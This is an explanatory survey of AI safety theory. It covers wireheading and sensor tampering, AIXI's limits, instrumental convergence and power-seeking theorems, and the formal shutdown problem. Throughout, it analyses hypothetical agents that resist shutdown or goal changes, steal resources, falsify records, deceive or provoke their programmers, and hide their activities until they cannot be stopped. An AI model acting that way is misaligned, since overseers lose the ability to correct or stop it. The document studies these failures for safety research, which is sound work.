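One response is to keep the idealised agent but stop using reward as its utility. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes exactly what goes wrong with reward. ("Wireheading", the general name for this kind of self-deception, comes from experiments in which rats neglected food to stimulate the pleasure centres of their brains.) The environment produces an inner reward ř, but the agent sees only an observed reward r = d(ř), where the function d represents any tampering. In an honest state, d leaves ř unchanged. If the agent has fixed its sensor to show 1, then r is 1 whatever ř is. A reward maximiser tries to increase r, even though its designers want ř to be high.

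Daniel Dewey argued in 2011 that reinforcement-learning agents will alter their environments to get rewards whether or not this achieves what their designers intended. He proposed value learners instead, which assign a probability to each candidate utility function, update those probabilities as evidence comes in, and maximise the average utility weighted by them. Suppose the routing program assigns a probability of 0.7 to its owner mainly wanting speed, in which case the strait has a utility of 10 and the long route 5. Otherwise the owner wants safety, and the utilities are 0 and 8. The strait then has an expected utility of 7 and the long route 5.9. If a message from the owner reduces the probability of "speed" to 0.4, the expected utilities become 4 and 6.8, so the program changes course. It gains nothing by forging such a message as long as it treats forgeries as no evidence. But the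 designers have to specify in advance what counts as evidence, and a mistake there could bring the problem back.

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed calculating utility in two steps. The agent first infers the most probable model of its environment from everything it has done and observed. It then computes utility from the state of the world in that model. Hibbard gave the example of his dogs, which he could not see or hear. He was confident that they were resting in the kitchen, and he judged their happiness from that belief.

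If the utility depends on whether one thing is true, such as whether the cargo has arrived, the second step is an ordinary average:

u(h) = P(arrived | h) × u(arrived) + P(not arrived | h) × u(not arrived)

Here h is the full history of actions and observations, and it has to include the actions. Suppose the log records an early arrival, but h also contains the program's own decision to write that entry. The entry is then no evidence that the ship has arrived. If the program's model gives a 0.01 chance of arrival, and arrival has a utility of 10 and failure 0, the program's expected utility after forging the entry is 0.1, whereas a reward maximiser would have received a reward of 10.

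Hibbard supported this with two worked examples rather than a proof for a broad class of agents. He also proved, under what he called usual assumptions, that his agents would not choose to change their own utility functions. Because the agent has to learn its model, the designers must define utility before they know what the model will contain. They can supply only descriptions, such as a person's name, address and photograph, and hope that the agent matches them to the right part of the model. Hibbard accepted that this could not work in an arbitrary environment, but expected it to work for agents that people design for the physical world.

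In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, he accepts that the agent's model must be accurate, but replies that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems than wireheading. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while drying his hair. This is a good answer to the objection that the model might contain mistakes, but it is less useful against a bad match between the description and the model. An agent could understand the world perfectly and still attach the description "healthy patient" to a patient's medical records, which would give it good reason to falsify them.

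Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, describes a further problem, which he calls corrupting the reward generator. An agent that learns its utility function from human values can raise its utility by changing people to make them easier to satisfy. Hibbard proposes judging outcomes at one time by the values people hold at a different time. An agent judged by today's values would then gain nothing by turning everyone into contented addicts tomorrow. The designers still have to decide whose values to use and from what time.

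### What AIXI leaves out

The entry *AIXI* in Arbital, an online reference on AI alignment, compares the agent to the perfect rolling sphere of elementary physics, which is unrealistic but necessary for understanding harder cases. The comparison is useful only to readers who know how AIXI differs from a realistic agent.

AIXI is not computable. Hutter describes it as limit-computable, meaning that an endless calculation can approach the answer, but nobody can in general tell when it has got there. In 2000 Hutter also described a version with limits on time and program length, now known as AIXItl. In each cycle it runs every program up to l bits long for t steps and uses the one with the best output. That takes roughly t × 2^l steps, so a limit of 100 bits requires more than 10³⁰ × t steps. A much cruder approximation, MC-AIXI-CTW, learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of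 poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. This showed that a scaled-down version could learn, but it could not test the arguments about tampering, because the program could only make moves in a game.

The choice of the universal machine U mattered more than Hutter had hoped. A program's length depends on the machine that runs it. In the original two-program example, suppose another machine needs 6 bits for the long program instead of 5. The probabilities become 8/9 and 1/9, left is worth 0.89 and right 0.56, and the agent chooses left instead of right. Solomonoff's predictor can recover from a poor choice of machine because new data eventually outweigh the initial bias, but AIXI sees only the results of the actions it takes. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that AIXI doesn't explore enough to correct the bias, which can last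 forever.

Jan Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes three machines whose initial weights, or priors, make agents of this kind fail badly. With the "indifference prior", every action looks equally good to an AIXI with a finite horizon, so its behaviour depends on how it breaks ties. The "Gödel prior" stops AIXItl from doing anything. The "dogmatic prior" can make AIXI follow any chosen computable policy, as long as the rewards it expects do not fall too close to zero. For example, the heaviest weight might go to a program in which any departure from a routine leads to zero reward forever. While the routine yields some reward, AIXI will not risk departing from it, so it never discovers that the program is false.

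Hutter had defended AIXI as the most intelligent agent possible, by a measure that averages performance over all computable environments, giving simpler ones more weight. Leike and Hutter proved that on a different universal machine, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum while any computable policy scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. They concluded that this undermines all existing optimality results for AIXI. Arguments that a superintelligent agent would do something because AIXI would are therefore about a family of agents, some of which perform very badly.

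This also weakens the argument about the delusion box. Ring and Orseau proved some of their points only for agents that already know their environment, and expected learning agents to eventually behave the same way, "as for AIXI". *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) reports that this expectation does not hold for AIXI in general. A reward maximiser with a bad enough prior might never try the box. But such an agent avoids tampering only because it explores badly, which researchers know how to improve. One method is Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acts for a while as if it were true. In the two-program example, it would act on the long program one time in five. Better exploration would also make the agent more likely to find the box.

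AIXI is also separate from its environment and interacts with it only through actions and perceptions. The formula includes a maximum for every cycle up to m, so it assumes that AIXI will keep choosing perfectly until then, whatever happens to the hardware. An AIXI robot could learn that dropping things on its foot lowers its reward, but it could not represent the possibility that cutting a particular cable would make it choose worse afterwards. None of its hypotheses could describe a world that contains AIXI either, since they are all computable and AIXI isn't. Orseau and Ring made the related point in 2012 that AIXI remembers its whole history perfectly, whereas a real agent's memory is part of the environment, which can alter it. Researchers now study such problems under the name "embedded agency".

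Ring and Orseau removed part of this separation by letting the environment rewrite the agent's code. They still had to assume that an infinitely fast computer outside the environment would run the code.

### AIXI with other utility functions

In December 2025 Wyeth and Hutter replaced AIXI's total reward with a general utility function over complete histories of actions and observations. They were motivated partly by the claim that AIXI would seek power under any system of rewards, and they studied when such a utility-based agent has a well-defined best policy. Earlier proposals of this kind include Alex Mennen's *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI* (2012). Mennen objected that AIXI can optimise only its input, not the parts of the world it cannot observe.

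An optimal policy does not always exist. For example, suppose an agent lives for ever and can press a button once, for a reward of 1 − 1/t if it presses in cycle t. Pressing in cycle 10 gives a reward of 0.9, and pressing in cycle 100 gives 0.99. Waiting one more cycle is always better, but an agent that waits for ever gets nothing. Wyeth and Hutter exclude such cases by requiring the utility function to be continuous, which means roughly that events in the distant future can make only a small difference to utility. They proved that an optimal policy exists under that condition.

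They also had to decide how to handle programs that stop producing output. If AIXI includes such programs among its hypotheses, its probabilities for the next observation can add up to less than 1. Earlier work treated the missing probability as the agent's chance of death. In one of their examples, rewards count for half as much with each cycle. A safe action gives a reward of 1 every time, so its total value is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. A perilous action gives a reward of 2 but has a 1/2 chance of killing the agent each time, so its total value is 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + …) = 2/3. An agent that treats the missing probability as death will choose the safe action. If all its rewards were negative, it would have a reason to seek death, since dying early would spare it further negative rewards.

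Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability corresponds to death. They suggest treating it as ignorance about what comes next. One way to do that is to assume the worst possible future. If rewards can be zero but never negative, that future is zero reward forever, which has the same value as death, so both interpretations give the same agent. With other utility functions, they can differ.

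This extension lets a designer specify a goal without setting up a reward channel for the agent to seize, but the designer still has to choose the goal. If the utility function depends only on observations, the agent has the same reason to use a delusion box as before. A utility function that also depends on actions could rank histories with tampering below those without it, as Hibbard's does, but the designer would have to recognise every form of tampering from a record of the agent's actions and observations.

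## The argument that most goals lead to the same dangerous sub-goals, from 2003

Replacing AIXI's reward with a goal about the world leaves the designer to choose the goal. Between 2003 and 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that even a modest goal would be unsafe. On their view, a capable agent with almost any goal has reasons to protect itself, keep its goal unchanged and acquire resources, and people may be an obstacle to this. Bostrom called this tendency instrumental convergence. Later researchers proved versions of it, but they disagree about how strong it is and whether it applies to real systems.

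### From paperclips to a general argument

Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. He imagined one whose only goal was to make as many paperclips as possible, because a well-meaning team of programmers had made a big mistake in designing its goal system. It would resist any attempt to alter this goal, and it would turn first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories. Bostrom did not specify the programmers' mistake, so the example doesn't require anybody to have ordered paperclips or worded an order badly.

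The paper also contains an early argument for goal preservation. An agent that wants X will not rationally turn itself into one that wants Y if the change would make X less likely. Bostrom found this reassuring because it meant that a superintelligence that started out friendly would not deliberately stop being friendly. He recommended giving it an explicit top goal, and thought the overall risk would be lowest if people built it as soon as possible, with great care. But the same argument implies that a superintelligence with a mistaken goal would try to keep that goal.

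In a 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky gave an example of a goal that looks benevolent. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer*, an AI that measured human happiness by the number of smiles might rearrange people's faces or fill the galaxy with tiny smiling ones. Such an AI could harm people without hating them, because they are made of atoms it could use for something else.

Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* and Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) generalised from such examples. Bostrom also pointed out in his paper that the first superintelligence might gain a decisive advantage over everybody else, and he restated the argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Together these works support the following argument.

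1. A highly intelligent agent can have almost any final goal.
2. Developers may fail to give an advanced AI the goal they intend, and may not discover this before they put it to use.
3. The AI will take the actions with the highest expected utility, or come close to doing so.
4. For most final goals, those actions include protecting itself and its goal and acquiring resources and power.
5. An AI far more capable than people could do these things despite their opposition and at their expense.
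6. Unless developers have solved the problem of giving the AI the right goal, they should therefore expect a catastrophe.

The conclusion needs all five premises. Omohundro supported the third by arguing that others could exploit an agent that did not maximise expected utility. *AI prediction case study 5* objects that an agent might judge it too dangerous to become "rational" in this sense. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends a version of the fourth premise. He is unsure how much weight to give the whole argument, because it isn't yet clear that aligning an AI's goals with its designers' intentions will be hard.

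### Can an intelligent agent want something pointless?

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) named the first premise the orthogonality thesis. It holds that, in principle, more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out the means to an end. A superintelligence might use that skill only to count the grains of sand on Boracay, or to calculate the digits of pi.

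Bostrom argues that a very clever agent could still count sand without seeing it as a waste of time. His argument can draw on David Hume's theory that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire, but it doesn't depend on that theory. He borrowed the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains except for those that fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild pain on any other day. This preference may be irrational, but he could still plan for it flawlessly. Similarly, there may be moral facts that a fully rational agent would recognise and act on, but an agent could be a superb planner without being able to recognise them.

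The thesis has minor exceptions. An agent with very little memory cannot hold a very complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. More importantly, the thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. It refutes the claim that intelligence guarantees good intentions, but it doesn't show how likely developers are to produce an AI with bad ones. Bostrom thought it would probably be technically easier to build a superintelligence that cared only about the digits of pi than one with human values, but that is a guess about engineering and depends on how developers build the system. He accepted, for instance, that an AI made by copying a human brain might inherit the person's motives.

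### Omohundro's list

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", by which he meant tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. Such a system would tend to

- model its own operation and improve itself;
- clarify its goals and represent them as a utility function;
- behave more like the rational agent of economics;
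- protect its utility function from modification, and its means of measuring utility from corruption;
- protect itself from harm;
- acquire resources and use them efficiently.

Bostrom's list of five is similar: self-preservation, goal preservation, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. Tarsney observes that most or all of these are forms of power, because they increase what an agent can bring about.

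Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, illustrated the drives with a chess robot whose utility function rewards winning as many games as possible against good players. He argued that the robot would resist being unplugged, break into computers and rob banks to pay for chess tutors. It would behave "like a paranoid human sociopath fixated on chess". Two of the drives show how much of this behaviour follows from maximising expected utility alone.

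### Deriving goal preservation

Suppose the robot has time for 1,000 more games and expects to win them all. Its owner wants to change its utility function so that it also values checkers. The changed robot would divide its time equally between the two games and win 500 of each. It would value all 1,000 wins, but the present robot makes the decision and values only chess. It resists the change because it would win 500 games of chess instead of 1,000.

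To put this generally, let U be the agent's present utility function and V the proposed replacement. Let π_U be the policy that is best according to U, and π_V the policy that is best according to V. If EU is expected utility measured by U, then

EU(π_U) ≥ EU(π_V)

because no policy can do better by U than the one that is best by U. The two sides are equal only if the new goal would lead the agent to act in a way that is also best by the old one. So an agent that maximises U never gains by adopting V, provided that the change affects nothing except its own later choices.

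That proviso accounts for most of the exceptions. If the owner will scrap the robot unless it accepts the change, accepting gives 500 wins and being scrapped gives none, so the robot should resist only if it has more than a 1 in 2 chance of succeeding. Omohundro similarly expected that a defeated military system would prefer a modified goal to destruction, and that a very poor system might accept payment for promoting a marketer's products.

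In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 conference talk, Omohundro (2009) gives three further exceptions. First, an agent's utility function might refer to itself, for example by counting the time during which the utility function stored in the agent is zero. Second, an agent might delete part of a large utility function to save storage space. Third, an agent might start to value retaliation for its own sake and show this to its rivals so that they believe its threats, an exception Omohundro credits to Carl Shulman. Bostrom made the same point about promises. An agent that visibly comes to value keeping its word can make deals that others would otherwise refuse.

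### Deriving resource acquisition

Let V(r) now stand for the highest expected utility that an agent can achieve with resources r. An agent with more resources can always leave the extra ones unused, so

V(r + extra) ≥ V(r)

and the left side is greater whenever the agent has some use for them. This is true of almost any goal that takes computing or physical work. But the inequality concerns resources that the agent gets for nothing, and Omohundro's bank robberies require more than that.

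Suppose the chess robot wins 60% of its games, so it expects 600 wins from 1,000. A second computer would raise its win rate to 70%. Earning the money for one would take as long as 20 games, leaving 0.7 × 980 = 686 expected wins. Stealing one would take as long as 5 games, leaving 0.7 × 995 = 696.5 if the theft succeeded. If the owner scrapped the robot for stealing, it would win nothing, so theft is the better choice only if the chance of being caught is below about 1.5%. The robot acquires the computer either way. Its utility function gives it no preference for the honest method, so whether it steals depends on how long each method takes and on the risks of theft.

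Hibbard, who proposed the model-based utility functions described earlier, objected to Omohundro's vocabulary because a utility maximiser has only one goal, maximising expected utility. He preferred to call its other supposed goals "unintended instrumental actions". The robot takes such an action only when it raises expected utility. If the chance of being caught is 2%, the robot buys its computer instead of stealing it, and has no suppressed urge to steal. Bostrom disliked "drive" for a similar reason. Most people have good instrumental reasons to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

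The choice of word affects how people think about safeguards. In his 2008 talk, Omohundro imagined designers who give a system a revulsion against changing its own code. He predicted that the system would treat the revulsion as a problem to solve, perhaps by building a second agent to run the changed code. This makes sense if the revulsion is a feeling that gets in the way of the system's goal, but the system has no reason to get rid of a revulsion that is part of its utility function. It will still build the second agent if its utility function penalises only changes to its own code, because then the designers have penalised the wrong thing.

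### Goals that look limited

Even an agent with a limited goal can have a reason to acquire resources. Bostrom considered an agent that wants to make just 32 paperclips. Suppose it has made them, and its utility is 1 if exactly 32 good paperclips exist and 0 otherwise. Its expected utility is then the probability that it has succeeded. A careful count might raise that from 0.99 to 0.999, and a second count to 0.9999. No amount of checking brings it to 1, so the agent will keep checking, and keep acquiring resources to check with, as long as doing so has no drawback and it has no better use for its time. It would stop if the drawbacks of another count outweighed the tiny gain.

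Bostrom attached conditions to most of his convergent goals. An agent that can get reliable advice may have little need of its own intelligence. He compared it to the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for life and digests part of its own brain. A superintelligence is most likely to expand without limit if it has no rivals and can make self-replicating spacecraft with little effort, because even slightly useful resources are then worth collecting. An agent that faces competitors of similar strength, or that lacks the technology to turn raw materials into something useful, may gain too little from expansion to justify the effort.

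Self-improvement can also conflict with goal preservation. A more capable version of the agent might have slightly different goals, and Omohundro recognised that even a subtle change could make all its future behaviour bad by the agent's present standards. He concluded that an agent would study itself closely before changing itself. But an agent that cannot control its successor's goals is in the same position as the human developers in the main argument, and may do better not to build a successor. Salib argues against the self-improvement drive in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2026). He adds that "want" can be a metaphor in such arguments, since all that matters is whether agentic systems act as if they had reasons and goals.

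Some critics rejected Omohundro's starting point. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a post on a Utrecht University blog, argues that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the space of moves it searches. Such a program cannot plan to stop someone from unplugging it, because its model contains a board and pieces but no people or plugs. This is true of chess programs, however strong they are at chess. Omohundro's robot is therefore a different kind of system, and his argument applies to agents that, like it, have a model of the wider world and can act beyond the game.

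### The power-seeking theorem

Nobody gave the argument a mathematical form of its own until 2016, when Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares studied an agent that allocates resources among the regions of a simplified universe, under set rules for how each region changes and produces new resources. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and co-authors proved a more general result for the Markov decision processes used in reinforcement learning.

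Suppose an agent comes to a fork. The left branch leads to one end state, A, and the right branch leads to a choice of three, B, C and D. The agent will stay for ever in whichever end state it reaches. We don't know its goal, so we draw a value for each of the four states independently from the same continuous distribution. Ties then have probability zero, and each state has a 1/4 chance of being the most valuable. The agent goes right if the most valuable state is B, C or D, which has probability 3/4. If the right branch led to 99 end states instead of three, the probability would be 0.99.

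The values need not be independent. Any four different values, such as 9, 5, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways, and in 18 of them the highest value goes to B, C or D. When Turner and his co-authors write that something holds for "most" goals, they mean it holds for most such rearrangements of any given goal.

They define the power of a position as, roughly, the best value an agent can get from it, averaged over possible goals. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the left branch has an average value of 1/2. The right branch has an average of 3/4, because the agent can choose the highest of three such values. Most goals therefore favour the position with more power.

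The agent also has to be patient. Suppose that B, C and D take one step longer to reach than A, that the extra step has no value in itself, and that each step of delay halves the value of a reward. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the right branch is best with probability only 3/8. If rewards instead keep 99% of their value at each step, the probability is 0.74.

### What the theorem assumes about goals

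The result depends on treating every end state alike. If developers make A the most valuable state for nine agents out of ten, those nine will go left, however many states lie to the right. The theorem does not rule this out, because it describes what someone who knows nothing about the agent's goal should expect. Developers who have trained a system and watched it work know something about its goal.

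The count also depends on how one divides up the outcomes. Suppose A means the agent has been switched off, and B, C and D are things it could do if left on. To an agent that cares only about its own activities, being switched off may well be a single outcome. An agent that cares about the wider world will distinguish many futures in which it is off, such as one where its owner gets the work done by other means and one where nobody does the work. It usually has less influence over which of these futures occurs than over what happens if it is left on, and that is a better reason to expect it to stay on than the number of outcomes.

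In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the result to agents that are not optimal. The extension depends on whether changing the agent's goal can redirect its choice from one end state to another. In the small case, a satisficer picks at random among the states it finds good enough, or among all four if none is. Its choices follow the values when they are rearranged, so over all rearrangements it ends up in each state a quarter of the time. It therefore goes right with probability 3/4, just as the optimal agent does. So does an agent that always picks the state it values least. An agent that first tosses a coin between left and right does not, because its goal doesn't affect the toss.

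This makes the result broader but changes what it is evidence for. If even an agent that consistently defeats its own purposes usually takes the branch with more options, the tendency in this case comes from the number of end states on that branch and doesn't show that the agent recognises power as useful. Omohundro gave a stronger reason to expect intelligent agents to seek power, which is that a planner that sees how resources would help it will make an effort to get them.

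Turner later cautioned against treating the theorems as evidence about trained networks. The first theorem describes policies that are optimal for a reward function. A trained network may not be optimal for its training reward, and may not pursue that reward at all. The second theorem covers more decision procedures, but applying it to networks would still require showing that training is a procedure of the right kind, and that the goals it tends to produce are not concentrated on states where the agent has little power.

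### Gallow's smaller biases

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow also considered an agent with randomly chosen desires and asked which choices instrumental rationality would favour. He found biases towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's desires, or give it more choices later. He found no bias towards the rest of Bostrom's list, including self-preservation and acquiring resources. He concluded that these biases at best weakly support the prediction of catastrophe.

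The bias against chance is easy to calculate in a simple case. An agent can choose outcome A, outcome B, or a fair coin toss between outcomes C and D. If we draw the agent's values for the four outcomes independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the coin toss is the best option with probability 7/24, or about 29%, while A and B are each best with probability about 35%. The toss is best less often because it averages two values, so it is less often extremely good. Without any bias, each option would be best about 33% of the time, so the bias is small and would be little help in predicting what any one agent will do.

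Gallow was also suspicious of proofs that agents value power. As Tarsney quotes him, if we define power as the ability to pursue one's ends effectively without incurring costs, it is bound to be instrumentally valuable. Gallow thought this made the claim easy to establish and uninteresting. In another 2024 paper, the philosopher David Thorstad examined the theorems from reinforcement learning and argued that they do not strongly support worries about catastrophe.

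### Tarsney's ranking of positions

Tarsney thinks the critics have shown a gap in the existing proofs but the original idea contains some truth. He drops the assumption that the agent maximises a discounted sum of rewards. His agent moves through a finite decision tree, in which some forks are its own choices and others are chance events. The tree has at least three possible final outcomes, and the agent may have any utility function over them. Each strategy gives the agent a lottery over outcomes, so a position in the tree is as good as the best lottery available from it.

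A "random agent" is one whose utility function is drawn from a probability distribution that treats all outcomes alike, rules out no pattern of utilities in advance, and gives zero probability to complete indifference. Tarsney distinguishes three strengths of convergence. A ranking of positions is weakly convergent if a random agent choosing between two positions is at least as likely to choose the higher one as the lower one. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the higher one, and absolutely convergent if it does so with probability 1. Each condition must hold for every permitted distribution.

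He tries four definitions of power:

| Definition | One position gives more power than another if | Strength of convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | It offers every lottery the other does, and at least one more | Strict |
| Interiority | It extends the other's set of lotteries in every direction | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | Inclusion holds once the outcomes have been relabelled | Weak only |
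| Permuted interiority | Interiority holds once the outcomes have been relabelled | Strict |

A general-purpose resource such as money can satisfy interiority. Suppose an agent can give any one of three outcomes a probability of 0.5, leaving 0.25 for each of the others, and could raise the 0.5 to 0.8 with more money. The money would help it get whichever outcome it likes best, so every agent that isn't indifferent between all three will prefer to have it. This conclusion is as strong as a claim about unknown goals can be, and it supports Omohundro's claim about resources. Tarsney admits that supposing any real resource helps with every possible end takes a good deal of idealisation.

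The same inclusion argument applies to survival and information. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left. If it could have got the same lottery by staying alive and doing nothing, survival offers that lottery and others too. That condition is open to question, because dismantling a robot releases parts that leaving it idle does not. Free information never removes an option, because the agent can ignore what it learns. This point is closely related to Good's theorem that free evidence is always worth looking at.

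Both definitions are so demanding that they will seldom exactly rank two real options, because most choices open some possibilities and close others. Relabelling makes it possible to compare positions that lead to different outcomes, but it also weakens the tendency. In one of Tarsney's examples, going up leads to a fixed lottery over outcomes 1, 2 and 3, with probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). Going down offers a choice between two lotteries over the same outcomes, (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Going down gives more power by permuted inclusion, since swapping outcomes 1 and 2 turns the upper lottery into the first of the lower two. But an agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 goes up and one with the opposite preference goes down, so a random agent is equally likely to do either.

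### Where power has no answer

Tarsney also proves that any measure of power that compares every pair of positions will fail to predict some choices of a random agent. Suppose there are four outcomes and two positions. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others.

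An agent that is easy to please gives one outcome a utility of 0 and the rest 1. In the first position it rules out the bad outcome and gets 1, while in the second it gets at most 5/6. An agent that is hard to please gives one outcome a utility of 1 and the rest 0. It gets 1/3 in the first position and 1/2 in the second. So whether a random agent prefers the first position depends on how many agents are easy to please, which somebody who knows nothing about their goals cannot tell.

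An agent might also have an intrinsic dislike of seeking power. Tarsney grants that this possibility would rule out absolute convergence. He thinks weak and strict convergence may still hold, since someone who knows nothing about an agent's preferences has no more reason to expect an aversion to power than an attraction to it. But developers who deliberately train an aversion into an agent have a reason to expect one. Tarsney does not claim that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random.

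Seeking power also doesn't always mean taking it from others. Tarsney describes friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that any of them could get any toppings just by suggesting them. Each has complete power over the order without taking any from the others. Agents do have to compete if they want different things and won't defer to one another, so the inference from an AI seeking power to people losing theirs depends on a conflict of goals.

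His results are most informative about agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No utility function ranks any position above absolute power, and near-absolute power is nearly as good. *Instrumental Convergence* on the If Anyone Builds It website, a recent restatement of the argument by its supporters, describes an agent with this kind of opportunity. The agent hides its activities until it has built infrastructure that people can't shut down, and it stops other projects from creating rivals.

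Even then, the agent has to compare the expected utility of seeking power with what it can expect otherwise. Suppose success has a utility of 0.9 and failure has a utility of 0. If p is the probability of failure, the attempt has an expected utility of (1 − p) × 0.9. An agent that can expect 0.5 without seeking power will try if p is below about 0.44, while one that can expect 0.85 will try only if p is below about 0.06. Tarsney expects power-seeking to be harder to predict in a world of many competing agents, where attempts are usually very risky and even the most powerful agents cannot expect to get close to absolute power.

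## The shutdown problem stated as mathematics, from 2015

Omohundro's chess robot resists its owner's attempt to unplug it because it can't win games while it is off. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute tried to write a utility function for an expected-utility maximiser with a shutdown button. They wanted the agent to perform its task well and also let its owner stop it.

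Soares and colleagues called an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists outside correction. Such an agent lets its programmers alter it or turn it off, and does not deceive or manipulate them. It repairs safety measures that break, or at least reports the damage, and it keeps itself correctable when it rewrites its own code or builds other agents. They chose shutdown, the crudest kind of correction, as a small test case and did not expect anyone to use their shutdown button on a real machine.

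### Two actions and a button

In the model, the agent takes an action a₁, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent sees which and takes a final action a₂. The probability of a press can depend on a₁, so the agent may be able to influence the programmers.

The programmers have a utility function U_N for normal work, which may contain mistakes, and another, U_S, which rewards shutting down. They want to combine these into one utility function U that meets five requirements:

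1. After a press, the agent has a reason to shut down.
2. It has no reason to prevent a press.
3. It has no reason to cause one.
4. It has a reason to build other agents only if they obey the button too.
5. Otherwise, it maximises U_N.

The obvious combination is to use U_N if the programmers don't press the button and U_S if they do. Whether this works depends on c, the utility the agent gets for shutting down. Suppose normal work is worth 10 and the programmers press the button half the time if the agent leaves them alone. The agent can deceive them, which lowers the probability of a press to 0.1, or provoke them, which raises it to 0.9. Either action reduces the value of its normal work by 1.

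- Leave them alone: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5c = 5 + 0.5c
- Deceive them: 0.9 × 9 + 0.1c = 8.1 + 0.1c
- Provoke them: 0.1 × 9 + 0.9c = 0.9 + 0.9c

The agent does better by deceiving its programmers than by leaving them alone if c is below 7.75, and better by provoking them if c is above 10.25. If manipulation carried no penalty, only c = 10 would be safe. Soares and colleagues proved that, for any manipulation of this kind, the first problem arises when c is low enough and the second when c is high enough. They thought a high value could be very dangerous, because an agent that could not reach its own button might deliberately cause harm to get its programmers to press it.

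*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein 2024) nevertheless defends building agents that want to shut down. It argues that an agent with access to its own off-button would press it, so an AI that escaped human control would turn itself off rather than harm anyone. This is a good reply as long as pressing the button is easier for the agent than provoking people into shutting it down.

### Utility indifference

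A fixed value of c will not stay right for long. If the agent wins the lottery, it can suddenly achieve more by normal work, so it has a new reason to avoid shutdown. Armstrong's method, called utility indifference, adjusts the compensation to each action. In the three-step model, Soares and colleagues write it as

U = U_N if there is no press
U = U_S + f(a₁) if there is a press

where f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁]

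Here E is an expected value. The first part of f gives the agent the utility it would expect from normal work if nobody pressed the button. The second part cancels the utility it expects from shutting down. A press therefore leaves the agent's expected utility unchanged, so the agent gains nothing by making a press more or less likely. In the example, leaving the programmers alone is now worth 10, and deceiving or provoking them is worth 9. The agent still shuts down after a press, because f does not depend on the final action and so does not change which final action is best.

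But the expected utility of every first action is now E[U_N | no press; a₁]. The agent therefore chooses its first action as if nobody will ever press the button, which breaks the fourth requirement. Suppose it is writing software to control the heavy machinery on a building site, and making the machines stop after a press would take an extra minute. The agent won't take that minute, because although U_S may heavily penalise machines that keep running, f cancels the penalty. *Human Control* (2023) distinguishes cases like this, where the agent obeys but the machines keep digging, by using one variable for the AI's decision to obey and another for whether it and all its subagents have shut down.

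This is a serious failure for the method, since Arbital's *Utility indifference* lists preserving the switch through self-modification among its aims.

The second and third requirements fail too. Suppose U_N is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent only watches, its expected utility is 5. It could instead build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. Then the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so E[U_N | no press] is 10, and the agent builds the arm. Heads is no more likely than before, but tails now always comes with a press, for which f compensates the agent in full. For the same reason, the agent would remove an arm that pressed the button on heads.

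Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about hypothetical events might solve the coin problem. They expected the building-site problem to be harder, because it comes from the compensation itself. They also pointed out that "shut down" is hard to define once an agent is active in the world. Stopping every machine on the site at once might endanger people nearby, while dismantling the unfinished building would require part of the agent to keep running for days.

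The coin example relies heavily on the idealisation, because only an agent that calculates conditional expectations exactly would be sure to find the trick. The building-site example relies on it much less, because any system that saves effort wherever its objective allows will leave out a safety feature that the objective doesn't reward.

Neither example proves that the requirements contradict one another. In the forum comment *OK, so we now have n=2 people who read this*, a researcher describes his 2019 proof that, under certain boundary conditions, an agent can satisfy six requirements, five of them from the 2015 paper.

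### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues instead modelled a robot that tries to maximise a person's utility but is uncertain what that utility is. If the person reaches for the switch, this is evidence that the robot's plan is bad.

The robot is considering an action and has three options. It can act at once, which includes disabling the switch or otherwise bypassing the person. It can switch itself off, which has a utility of 0. Or it can defer by telling the person what it plans to do and waiting for her to allow it or switch the robot off.

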